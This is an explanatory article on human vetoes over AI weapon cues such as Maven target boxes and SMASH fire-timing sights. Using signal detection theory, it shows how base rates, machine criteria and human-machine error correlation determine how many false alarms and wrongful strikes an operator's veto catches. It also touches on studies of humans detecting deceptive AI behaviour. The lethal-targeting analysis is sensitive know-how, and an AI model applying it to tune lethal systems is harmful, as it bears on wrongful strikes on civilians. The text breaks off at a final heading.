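# How the reliability of AI cues shapes whether human weapon vetoes mean anything

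## What is a human veto over an AI weapon cue?

A human veto over an AI weapon cue is a person's power to refuse a strike that a machine has proposed or made ready. The cue is an output that marks something as a target or signals that it is time to fire. A person can veto the strike by withholding approval or by stopping an action already under way. Armed forces use both kinds of cue today, in software that sorts satellite and drone imagery and in sights that clamp to a rifle.

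A person with the power to veto an AI weapon cue will not necessarily catch the machine's mistakes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, concluded from two laboratory experiments that putting a human in the loop does not by itself assure a meaningful human contribution to the outcome. How much a veto can contribute depends on how often the machine errs, in which direction, and whether the person has any information the machine lacks.

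### Cues that point and cues that fire

Target cueing tells a person where a possible target is, or what it is. A well-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a boxed target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same screen.

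*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. It classes the system as decision support, meaning software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Strike requests go through the chain of command for approval. There are therefore at least two chances to refuse, since an analyst can reject the label and a commander can reject the request. Both may have little time to do so. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", so vetoes count toward the total. One person making those decisions in sequence would have 3.6 seconds for each.

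A yellow box also carries less information than its place in this workflow suggests. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and told reporters that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

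This is one contested incident and gives no error rate. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the people inside are lawful targets. For the purpose of judging a veto, a false alarm is a cue on something that is not a lawful or intended target, so a detector can identify every vehicle correctly and still produce many false alarms.

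Soldiers may soon see the same kind of box in a head-worn display. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes systems under development for the US Army that would show threat information this way. The paper's virtual-reality simulation put a box around each approaching soldier and, to simulate errors, around some civilians.

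In fire cueing, the machine signals when to fire, or releases the round once its conditions are met. The SMASH sights made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter do the latter. Wasserbly (2023) explains in *AUSA 2023* that the sight picks out a target in its field of view and displays a box around it, and the shooter selects and locks on to the target with a switch on the weapon's forestock. The shooter then squeezes the trigger and follows through, but the weapon fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, allowing for any target movement. Smart Shooter's data sheet, *SMASH 3000* (2026), gives the sequence as aim, suggest, lock, fire, and lists a part named the "Fire Timing Mechanism".

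So one device gives both kinds of cue. The box marks what might be worth shooting at, while the timed release concerns only whether the bullet will hit the target the shooter has locked on to. If the shooter locked on to the wrong person, a sight of this kind could time every shot perfectly and still hit the wrong person. This is plausible because the data sheet lists ground targets out to 300 metres as well as small drones out to 100. The current American purchases are for shooting down drones. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports a contract worth up to $150 million from the US military's counter-drone task force.

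### When doing nothing stops the strike, and when it does not

A veto can work in two ways. Under an approval veto, the weapon does not act until a person agrees. Under an override veto, the weapon acts unless a person stops it.

American policy has its own names for roughly the same pair. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, describes "human in the loop" weapons as those that engage only targets a human operator has selected. The *Defense Primer* (2024) describes "human on the loop" weapons as those whose operators can monitor an engagement and halt it. The match is inexact because the first category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the operator cannot control after launch. A human in the loop has therefore chosen the target but may have no chance to reverse the decision.

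These categories depend on the operator's role and very little on the weapon's sophistication, according to the latest edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The same recognition software could therefore be used with either form of veto. The labels also mislead people. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons under an operator's supervision, so a weapon can be officially "autonomous" and still have a human with a stop button. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for routinely conflating the terms. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive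 within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

For catching errors, the important difference between approval and override vetoes is what happens when the operator fails to respond because they are tired, busy with another screen or undecided. Under an approval veto the strike does not happen, though any real target may get away. If the operator has an override veto instead, the strike goes ahead, and every false alarm during that time becomes an attack.

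The override form is attractive because it is fast, and an incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to press "yes". The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, but not to select humans as targets.

Real systems can combine approval and override. A SMASH shooter approves a shot in advance by choosing a target and squeezing the trigger, and the computer then picks the moment to fire. A shooter who has second thoughts after the squeeze is in the position of an override operator, with whatever fraction of a second remains before the sights line up. If an operator approves targets by reflex, one click per box, the results may not differ much from those of an override. Finding out whether they do requires evidence from military operations, not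 just knowledge of the design.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

To ask whether a veto catches errors, we need to describe machine and human errors in the same terms. We can do this with signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the 1950s for signals in noisy channels. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with a foggy street at night. You hear something like footsteps, half see a shape, and have to decide whether somebody is there. The theory treats all your evidence (sounds, outline, a trace of perfume) as adding up to a single number, its strength. This number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies, and an empty street sometimes produces a higher number than an occupied one.

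The listener example also applies to a target detector, which gives a score to each object it examines. The scores of real targets form one bell curve, and the scores of everything else form another, centered lower on the scale. The two curves overlap, and a score in the overlap could belong to a target or to something else. The detector therefore needs a cut-off, so that it cues every object scoring above it and ignores the rest. Four outcomes are then possible.

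| | Machine cues it | Machine does not cue it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hit | Miss |
| Not a target | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two quantities fix how often each outcome occurs. The first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the means of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation:

d′ = (mean score of targets − mean score of non-targets) ÷ standard deviation

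At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the detector cannot tell targets from anything else. As d′ increases, the curves overlap less. The second quantity is the response criterion, or cut-off, which is how much evidence the detector requires before it cues.

A machine's sensitivity, d′, depends on the sensor, the training data and the scene, while its criterion is a setting that someone can change. Suppose a machine cues 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. If its scores follow the standard bell curves, its criterion sits 1.28 standard deviations above the average non-target and 1.28 below the average target, so d′ is about 2.56. Lowering the criterion by 0.6 makes the machine cue 97% of targets, but also about 25% of non-targets. Raising it by 0.6 from its original position cuts false alarms to 3% of non-targets, but also cuts hits to 75% of targets. In all three cases d′ is 2.56, because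 moving the criterion doesn't change how well the machine can tell a launcher from a lorry. When a developer announces fewer false alarms, it therefore makes sense to ask whether the machine now misses more targets.

Where the line ought to go depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Landy gives the rule. Call the likelihood ratio the number of times more probable a given score is if the object is a target than if it is not. The detector should respond "target" when

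likelihood ratio ≥ (non-targets ÷ targets) × (what is at stake in getting a non-target right ÷ what is at stake in getting a target right)

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and a fifth of objects are targets, a "target" cue is justified only when the evidence favours "target" by at least 4 to 1. If one object in fifty is a target, the ratio must be at least 49 to 1. The 90%/10% machine has its line midway between the curves, where the ratio is 1 to 1. That is the right place only if half of all objects are targets or if misses are much worse than false alarms.

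The rarity of targets and the harm from errors can favour different criteria. Landy's examples are baggage screeners and radiologists. Bombs and tumours are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one is dangerous, which favours a lenient one. He cites evidence that people choose criteria badly when the odds are far from even. A crew defending a ship faces the same conflict as the screener. For someone choosing strikes in a city, the rarity of targets and the harm of killing the wrong people both favour a strict criterion. The person with the veto also has a criterion, which should shift once a cue has appeared.

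### Counting 1,000 objects

Suppose the 90%/10% machine examines 1,000 objects, of which 200 are targets. It cues 180 of the targets and misses 20. It also cues 80 of the 800 non-targets and correctly ignores the other 720. That makes 260 cues, 80 of them wrong.

Now point it at a different 1,000 objects, of which only 20 are targets, and change nothing else.

| | 200 targets in 1,000 | 20 targets in 1,000 |
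|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 18 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Correct rejections | 720 | 882 |
| Total cues | 260 | 116 |
| Share of cues that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Share of uncued objects that are not targets | 97% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The share of cues that are right is the positive predictive value, and its counterpart for uncued objects is the negative predictive value. The proportion of targets among everything examined is the base rate. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, set out how they connect, by Bayes' rule:

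positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The drop from 69% to 16% can happen without a malfunction. The machine wrongly flags a tenth of non-targets, and when nearly everything is a non-target, those false alarms far outnumber the real targets. At a base rate of one in ten, half of this machine's cues are wrong, and below that, most are. A more accurate machine has the same problem at a lower base rate. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. When 1% of bags contain threats, only 16% of its alarms are real.

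They also suggest why people get this wrong. The operator may not know the base rate, or may know it and neglect it. It is also easy to confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. A person with a veto needs the second number, but developers and officials tend to quote something else. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Nobody can work out from that figure alone what share of the algorithm's detections were right, let alone what share marked lawful targets. Overall accuracy can be nearly worthless when targets are rare. In the second column of the table, for example, a machine that never cued anything would be 98% accurate.

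A machine's reliability also changes when it is used somewhere other than where it was tested. The base rate depends on the location, so a trial range where one object in five is a target is little guide to a city. Sensitivity changes too. Probasco's interviewees in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. Gardony and colleagues note that current classifiers do poorly in complex, changing surroundings that their training data did not capture. An operator who learned from experience that two boxes in three mark real targets could keep believing that in a place where only one in six does.

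### The errors a veto can reach

An operator can veto only what the AI cues. The first column of the table has 260 cues, so the operator has 260 chances to veto. A flawless operator would stop all 80 false alarms and approve all 180 correct cues. The human and machine together would still find only 180 of the 200 targets, because the AI never cued the other 20. Those 20 are among 740 uncued objects, and finding them would mean searching all 740, which is a different job from judging cues and needs different staffing.

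In an air campaign, missing a target may only let a vehicle escape. If the target is an attack drone heading for a barracks, missing it is the lethal error, and the operator's right to refuse cannot prevent it.

The machine's criterion therefore matters in a way that is easy to overlook. Here are the three earlier settings applied to 1,000 objects, 200 of which are targets.

| Setting (all with d′ = 2.56) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cues | Share of cues that are right | Overall accuracy |
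|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 194 | 6 | 198 | 392 | 49% | 80% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 69% | 90% |
| Strict | 150 | 50 | 24 | 174 | 86% | 93% |

Whoever sets the criterion decides which errors the operator can correct. The strict setting looks best by the two percentages on the right, but it fails to cue 50 targets, and a veto can't correct those misses. The lenient setting would be the best of the three with a flawless operator, who would strike 194 targets and no one by mistake, but it would lead to 198 wrong strikes with an operator who approves every cue. The choice of setting therefore depends partly on how good the operator's vetoes are expected to be.

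Real operators are somewhere in between, and two figures describe them: the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's false alarms they veto, and the wrongful veto rate, which is the share of correct cues they veto. For example, an operator might have a catch rate of 70% and a wrongful veto rate of 10%. With 200 targets in 1,000 objects and the machine at its middle setting, this operator vetoes 56 of the 80 false alarms and lets through the other 24, along with 162 correct cues. About 13% of the resulting strikes are wrong. If only 20 objects in 1,000 are targets, the same operator, with the same machine and the same veto rates, lets through 29 false alarms and 16 correct cues, and about 64% of the strikes are wrong.

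To reach even a 70% catch rate, the person must have some evidence of their own. Douer and Meyer treat the human and the machine as two detectors, and point out that the second is redundant if the two are perfectly correlated. An analyst who sees only the grainy frame the software used may well be fooled by the same shadow. A ground report or ten more minutes of video would make the analyst's errors at least partly separate from the software's. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of the human share in a decision that falls to zero when the cue completely determines what the person does, even if that person has formal authority to decide.

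The calculations above also assume that the operator's catch rate stays the same as the machine goes from mostly right to mostly wrong, which is probably unrealistic. An operator who has seen five out of every six boxes turn out to be false alarms is unlikely to treat the next one the way they treated the first.

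## How many cue errors should a rational veto-holder catch?

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how sceptical a run of false alarms should make an operator, given some assumptions about what the operator sees and values. Robinson and Sorkin did this in 1985 with the contingent criterion model. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the model as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no cues. In the model, the machine classifies the object first, and the person then adopts a lenient criterion if the machine has cued it and a strict one if it has not.

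"Rational" here means only that the veto-holder makes the choice with the best average outcome, given their evidence, the machine's record and the value they put on each result.

### One criterion after a cue, another after silence

In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 objects are targets, so non-targets outnumber targets by 4 to 1. Somebody judging them without a machine, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, therefore needs evidence that favours "target" by at least 4 to 1 before calling an object a target. A cue changes those odds. The 90%/10% machine cues 260 objects, of which 180 are targets and 80 are not, so most cued objects are targets. Among the 740 uncued objects, non-targets outnumber targets by 36 to 1.

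The optimal criterion after a cue follows from these odds and from what is at stake:

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(value of a correct refusal − value of a wrongful strike) ÷ (value of a correct strike − value of a wrongful veto)]

p is the probability that the object is a target given the cue, which is the positive predictive value. In the second bracket, the numerator is the value of a correct veto minus the value of a wrongful strike, and the denominator is the value of a correct strike minus the value of a wrongful veto. Wrongful strikes and wrongful vetoes normally have negative values, so subtracting them makes each difference larger. "Equal stakes" means that the two differences are equal, so the second bracket equals 1.

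β is a likelihood ratio, and sets how strongly the person's own evidence must favour "target" before they should approve the strike. When β is below 1, they should approve some strikes even though their own evidence leans slightly against.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the formula to a schematic weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets under human supervision. Its operator may also strike objects that the machine has not cued, and so needs the criterion for uncued objects as well. Someone who holds only a veto never uses that criterion. In the present example, they would miss few extra targets as a result, because a person of moderate ability who searched all 740 uncued objects, and required evidence of 36 to 1 in favor of a target before striking, would recover only about one of the 20 missed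 targets.

The formula is the same for an approval veto and an override veto. Douer and Meyer point out that the operator has the same information and the same two choices in both cases, and only which choice requires action differs. This equivalence holds as long as the operator has time to decide and is paying attention, which are both assumptions of the model.

### The calculation for 80 false alarms

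We assume that the veto-holder has a sensitivity of d′ = 1.5, well below the machine's 2.56, that their evidence is independent of the machine's, and that the stakes are equal. A report from an observer on the ground might be close to independent if the machine has only drone video.

The chance that a cued object is a target is 180 ÷ 260, or 69%. The criterion is therefore

β = (80 ÷ 260) ÷ (180 ÷ 260) = 80 ÷ 180 = 0.44

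In other words, the veto-holder should refuse only when their own evidence favours "not a target" by more than 2.25 to 1.

The next step turns this ratio into a cutoff on the person's scale of evidence. If zero is the midpoint between the two bell curves, then the average target lies at +0.75 and the average non-target at −0.75, and the cutoff is

c = ln β ÷ d′ = −0.81 ÷ 1.5 = −0.54

The veto-holder refuses everything that falls below −0.54. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the two rates are

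catch rate = Φ(c + d′ ÷ 2) = Φ(0.21) = 58%

wrongful veto rate = Φ(c − d′ ÷ 2) = Φ(−1.29) = 10%

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on aided detection, derives the criterion and cutoff in the same way and then combines the results for cued and uncued objects.

The best veto-holder stops about 47 of the 80 false alarms and blocks about 18 of the 180 correct cues. Of the 195 strikes that go ahead, 17% are wrong, compared with 31% if nobody had vetoed any. The vetoes reduce the total number of mistakes on cued objects, counting both wrongful strikes and wrongful vetoes, from 80 to 51.

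A veto-holder doing their best has a catch rate of 58%. They could catch more cue errors, but might make more mistakes overall. Suppose they distrusted the machine, ignored the cue and kept to the 4-to-1 criterion that suited them when working alone. They would stop 95% of the false alarms, but they would also refuse 57% of the correct cues, or about 102 targets. They would make 106 mistakes in total, more than if they had approved every cue without looking. Bartlett and McCarley discuss a rule of this kind, under which the pair reports a target only if person and machine both do, among the inefficient ways of combining two judgments.

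A rational veto-holder should catch a much larger share of the errors where most cues are wrong, which Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted is common even with very sensitive detectors. With 20 targets in 1,000 objects, the 90%/10% machine produces 18 correct cues and 98 false alarms, so β rises to 5.4. The same person should now catch 97% of the false alarms, even though this means refusing 65% of the correct cues. If they moved from the first place to the second and kept their old criterion, they would let through about 41 false alarms, compared with three for the best veto-holder. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows p, which is needed to use the formula, but in a new theatre an operator may be guessing.

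### What changes when the machine improves

Suppose the developers improve the software, but the person holding the veto stays the same. The software still cues 180 of the 200 targets, but it now gives only 8 false alarms, which is 1% of non-targets, down from 10%. 96% of its cues are now right.

The criterion falls to 8 ÷ 180, or 0.044. The veto-holder should now refuse only when their own evidence favours "not a target" by more than 22.5 to 1. With a d′ of 1.5, they rarely have evidence that strong, even when the object isn't a target. The cutoff moves to −3.11 ÷ 1.5 = −2.08, and the catch rate drops to Φ(−1.33), or 9%.

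| | β | Cutoff | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 false alarms, equal stakes, human d′ = 1.5 | 0.44 | −0.54 | 58% | 10% |
| 8 false alarms, equal stakes, human d′ = 1.5 | 0.044 | −2.08 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 8 false alarms, a wrongful strike weighs ten times as much, human d′ = 1.5 | 0.44 | −0.54 | 58% | 10% |
| 8 false alarms, equal stakes, human d′ = 3 | 0.044 | −1.04 | 68% | 0.6% |

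In the second row, the best veto-holder refuses about one cue in the batch of 188, and more than seven of the eight false alarms go through. If they kept their old catch rate of 58%, they would stop four more false alarms but block 17 more real targets, which is a worse result if the two errors are equally bad. By this measure the veto has become almost worthless, since even its best use only reduces the mistakes on cued objects from 8 to 7.7.

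The last row shows that a veto can be useful even when the machine is good. A person with d′ = 3 gets evidence stronger than 22.5 to 1 quite often, so they can catch 68% of the false alarms while blocking only about one correct cue in 180. The machine is better than this person at telling targets from non-targets, with a d′ of about 3.6, but the veto still helps because the calculation assumes that the two make different mistakes.

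### When a wrongful strike weighs more

Equal stakes is a strange assumption for most strikes, because it treats letting a real target go as exactly as bad as killing people who were not a target. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, the second bracket of the formula is 10 and β is 8 ÷ 180 × 10 = 0.44, the same as for the old machine at equal stakes. The catch rate then returns to 58%, and the rate of wrongful vetoes returns to 10%.

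The veto-holder now refuses about 22 times. Fewer than five of those refusals stop a false alarm, and nearly 18 block a real target. About four in five of the vetoes are therefore mistakes, even though the veto-holder is doing the right thing by their own values. A commander who reviewed only how often the vetoes were justified might well conclude that this operator was too nervous for the job.

Higher stakes can raise the catch rate further, but the person will then also refuse more correct cues. How many more depends on their sensitivity (d′). With d′ = 1.5, catching 96% of false alarms means refusing 60% of correct cues. With d′ = 3, it means refusing about 10%. Instructing operators to be more careful changes their criterion but gives them no better evidence, so they catch more false alarms only by refusing more correct cues.

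The formula's result also depends on whose values go into it. Douer and Meyer allow that these may be the values of the operator, the system's designers or the organisation that uses it, and that they may differ. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. By the measure they propose, the operator contributes less than 10% of the outcome when both use similar criteria, but 40–50% when the operator's criterion is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. The contribution is larger because an operator whose values differ from the designers' has reason to follow the cues less.

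The incentives can also work the other way. An army might blame operators for every target that escapes but blame the software for wrongful strikes. For an operator in that army, a wrongful strike might matter only a tenth as much as a wrongful veto. With the old machine and its 80 false alarms, that gives β = 0.044. The operator would catch 9% of the errors, the same share as the operator with the much better machine, despite facing ten times as many false alarms.

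Whoever sets the machine's criterion also has to take the veto-holder into account. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, found that designers usually chose the setting at which the automated detector performed best by itself, and that this was not the best setting for detector and human together. The table below illustrates their point with the 90%/10% machine. It counts all mistakes in 1,000 objects at equal stakes, including targets that the machine never cued. The veto-holder has d′ = 1.5 and adjusts to each setting.

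| Setting of the machine | Mistakes if every cue is approved | Mistakes with the best veto-holder | Of these, wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 204 | 95 | 44 |
| Middle | 100 | 71 | 33 |
| Halfway between middle and strict | 78 | 66 | 25 |
| Strict | 74 | 70 | 16 |

The strict setting does best when nobody vetoes anything, which includes the case where a veto-holder approves everything. With a competent veto-holder, the halfway setting does better because it cues more of the real targets and the person can remove some of the extra false alarms. But it also leads to nine more wrongful strikes than the strict setting, so anyone who gives wrongful strikes extra weight may still prefer the strict setting.

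### Why a high approval rate does not prove bias

The numbers above show that a careful operator can approve 187 of 188 cues. An operator who clicked "approve" without looking would have approved all 188, only one more. An investigator might take 187 approvals as a sign of automation bias, meaning that the operator follows the machine even when it is wrong, but the approval rate can't distinguish the careful operator from the one who didn't look.

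A veto-holder's criterion for approving a cue should suit the odds and the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Reflexive suspicion is the opposite fault, a criterion too strict. On this definition, an operator who approves 99% of cues may be relying on the machine too much, too little or by the right amount, depending on the machine's errors and their consequences.

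*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about advice in general. It models taking advice as a detection task, in which the person tries to tell good advice from bad. Readiness to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

But being less accurate than the machine is no reason to stop checking altogether. Bartlett and McCarley describe a strategy in which either the human or the machine, whichever is more sensitive, decides every case. With the machine that gives 80 false alarms, the veto-holder would approve all 260 cues and make 80 mistakes, compared with 51 under the contingent criterion. With 8 false alarms, the strategy adds less than one mistake at equal stakes, but at ten-to-one stakes it raises the weighted error total from 51 to 80.

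The model is a standard for judging operators' behaviour, and it describes their actual behaviour only roughly. Bartlett and McCarley report that people move their criterion in the right direction after a cue but not far enough. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaving money on the table* that people fell furthest short of the optimum with the most reliable aids.

The same standard can help in judging a single decision after something has gone wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that proves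 correct, given how many such warnings are false. They propose comparing the person's action with the best one available given the information that person had at the time.

For a strike, this would mean asking what share of similar cues had been right, what else the operator could see, and how much weight the operator should have given to the risk of a wrongful strike. Under that test, an approval that killed the wrong people could still be reasonable. The fault might then lie with whoever accepted a 4% chance of a false alarm, or with whoever gave the operator information that allowed a d′ of no more than 1.5.

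### When person and machine make the same mistakes

Every catch rate so far is based on the assumption that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's. Douer and Meyer state this assumption in their weapon model, and suggest that it may hold when the person and the machine observe different properties of an object, such as its optical and electromagnetic signatures. It fails when an analyst sees only the video frame the software used, or when a person's separate sensor has trouble with the same kinds of object as the machine's.

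Consider the shared frame first. The machine's false alarms are not a random sample of non-targets. They are the ones whose scores came out high, because of a shadow, say, or an awkward angle. If the machine cues 10% of non-targets, those it cues score on average 1.76 standard deviations above the typical non-target. The targets it cues score only 0.20 above the typical target, since it cues nearly all of them. If the analyst's impressions are correlated with the machine's scores, they inherit part of both shifts. For an analyst with d′ = 1.5 and a correlation of r among objects of the same kind, the distance between the average cued target and the average cued non-target is

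1.5 − r × (1.76 − 0.20) = 1.5 − 1.56r

With r = 0.3, the distance shrinks to about 1.0, and the best catch rate at equal stakes falls from 58% to about 41%. With r = 0.6, the distance is about 0.6, and the best catch rate is only 9%. The same analyst would still score d′ = 1.5 when tested on ordinary objects.

The improved machine makes this worse. The 1% of non-targets that it wrongly cues average 2.67 standard deviations above the typical non-target, so the distance is 1.5 − 2.47r, which reaches zero when r is about 0.6. Improving the software removes the mistakes that were easiest to recognise, and the remaining ones are more likely to fool the analyst too.

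The other problem can arise even with separate sensors, because some non-targets resemble targets. Suppose an analyst can tell missile launchers from ordinary vehicles with a d′ of 3, but from tanker lorries with a d′ of only 1, and tanker lorries cause nearly all of the software's 80 false alarms. A trial on ordinary traffic would predict a catch rate of 89%, but the best this analyst can do on the objects the software actually cues is 38%.

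Most of the recent evidence on how strongly human and machine errors overlap comes from written questions, not imagery. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 416 people with AI models on 3,957 items that tested, among other things, factual knowledge and the ability to spot unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Groups of three people, working without help, were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that the model Sonnet got wrong. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, compared with the roughly 22% expected if their errors had been independent.

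*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller share. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, although the AI was wrong on 31%. Some of the overlap between human and AI errors in both studies must come from questions that are hard for everyone, and some from pooling easy tasks with difficult ones. That explanation is little reassurance about vetoes, because a blurred image of a distant lorry is also hard for everyone.

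People were still a better check on the AI than another AI would have been, because their errors overlapped less with the model's. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, a rival model. The overlap also varied with the subject. In detecting deception, people were relatively often right when the model was wrong, while on questions about bias the model was often right when people were wrong. A figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and these studies don't show how often an imagery analyst and a vehicle detector will misidentify the same lorry.

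Showing people the machine's output may increase the overlap between their errors and the machine's. When Shi and colleagues showed participants Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, the participants correctly answered only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy.

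It is also hard to make a machine err differently from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly so on a forecasting benchmark. The researchers instructed the models to reason unconventionally, to correct for human errors or to rely on different information. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned the correlation negative.

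In the extreme case, the person's evidence does not help them tell the machine's correct cues from its false alarms, and their d′ on cued objects is 0. Every cue then looks equally convincing, so they should approve all of them if β is below 1 and refuse all of them if it is above 1. If a wrongful strike weighs ten times as much as a wrongful veto, that means refusing all 260 cues from the machine with 80 false alarms and approving all 188 from the machine with 8. If they refused only some of a machine's cues, they would block real targets at the same rate as they caught false alarms.

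## Do false alarms and misses change people's responses differently?

A rational veto-holder uses one criterion for cued objects and another for uncued ones. Joachim Meyer, who co-wrote the responsibility studies described earlier, called the two resulting behaviours compliance and reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance is acting on a cue, and reliance is taking no action or precaution because the machine gives no cue. An analyst who approves a strike on a lorry that the software has boxed is complying with the software, and an analyst who never searches outside the boxes is relying on it.

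Meyer's analysis implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, because they lower the share of cues that are right, and that misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence less trustworthy. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in principle, each error should affect only one behaviour, because the positive predictive value matters after a cue and the negative predictive value matters after silence.

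On the machine with three settings, this would mean that an operator using the lenient setting should examine each box closely and ignore the rest of the picture, because 49% of cues are right and 99% of uncued objects are non-targets. At the strict setting, 86% of cues are right and 94% of uncued objects are non-targets, so the operator should approve boxes more readily and spend more time searching outside them.

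An older name for the fall in compliance is the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, trace it to a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. After many false alarms, people respond late or stop responding. Some of this is sensible, because a rational operator refuses most cues when only 16% of them are right. Distrust becomes a fault when it exceeds what the machine's record justifies, or when people answer true alarms as slowly as false ones.

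### Drone pilots with unreliable alarms

Much of the early evidence comes from the University of Illinois, where volunteers flew simulated drones. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants navigated, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems for faults with the help of an alarm. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of the faults, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

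In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of the 60% alarms gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm.

| Alarm | Time to first look at the gauges, busy periods | Faults detected, busy periods | Share of viewing time on the gauges, quiet periods |
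|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 s | 92% | 13% |
| Perfect | 4.5 s | 100% | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 16 s | 42% | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 4 s | 58% | 19% |

Pilots whose alarm often sounded for nothing took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, almost as long as pilots who had no alarm. They then seem to have checked for several more seconds before responding. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss faults looked within four seconds when it did sound, but watched the gauges more closely the rest of the time. So far, these results fit Meyer's pattern.

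The 11% in the last column is harder to explain. This alarm sounded for nearly every real fault, so these pilots had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent, yet they watched them about twice as much as the pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had produced a general distrust. But the evidence is thin, because each pilot met only ten faults and the two unreliable alarms differed by only a few errors.

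### Thirty-two false alarms in eighty trials

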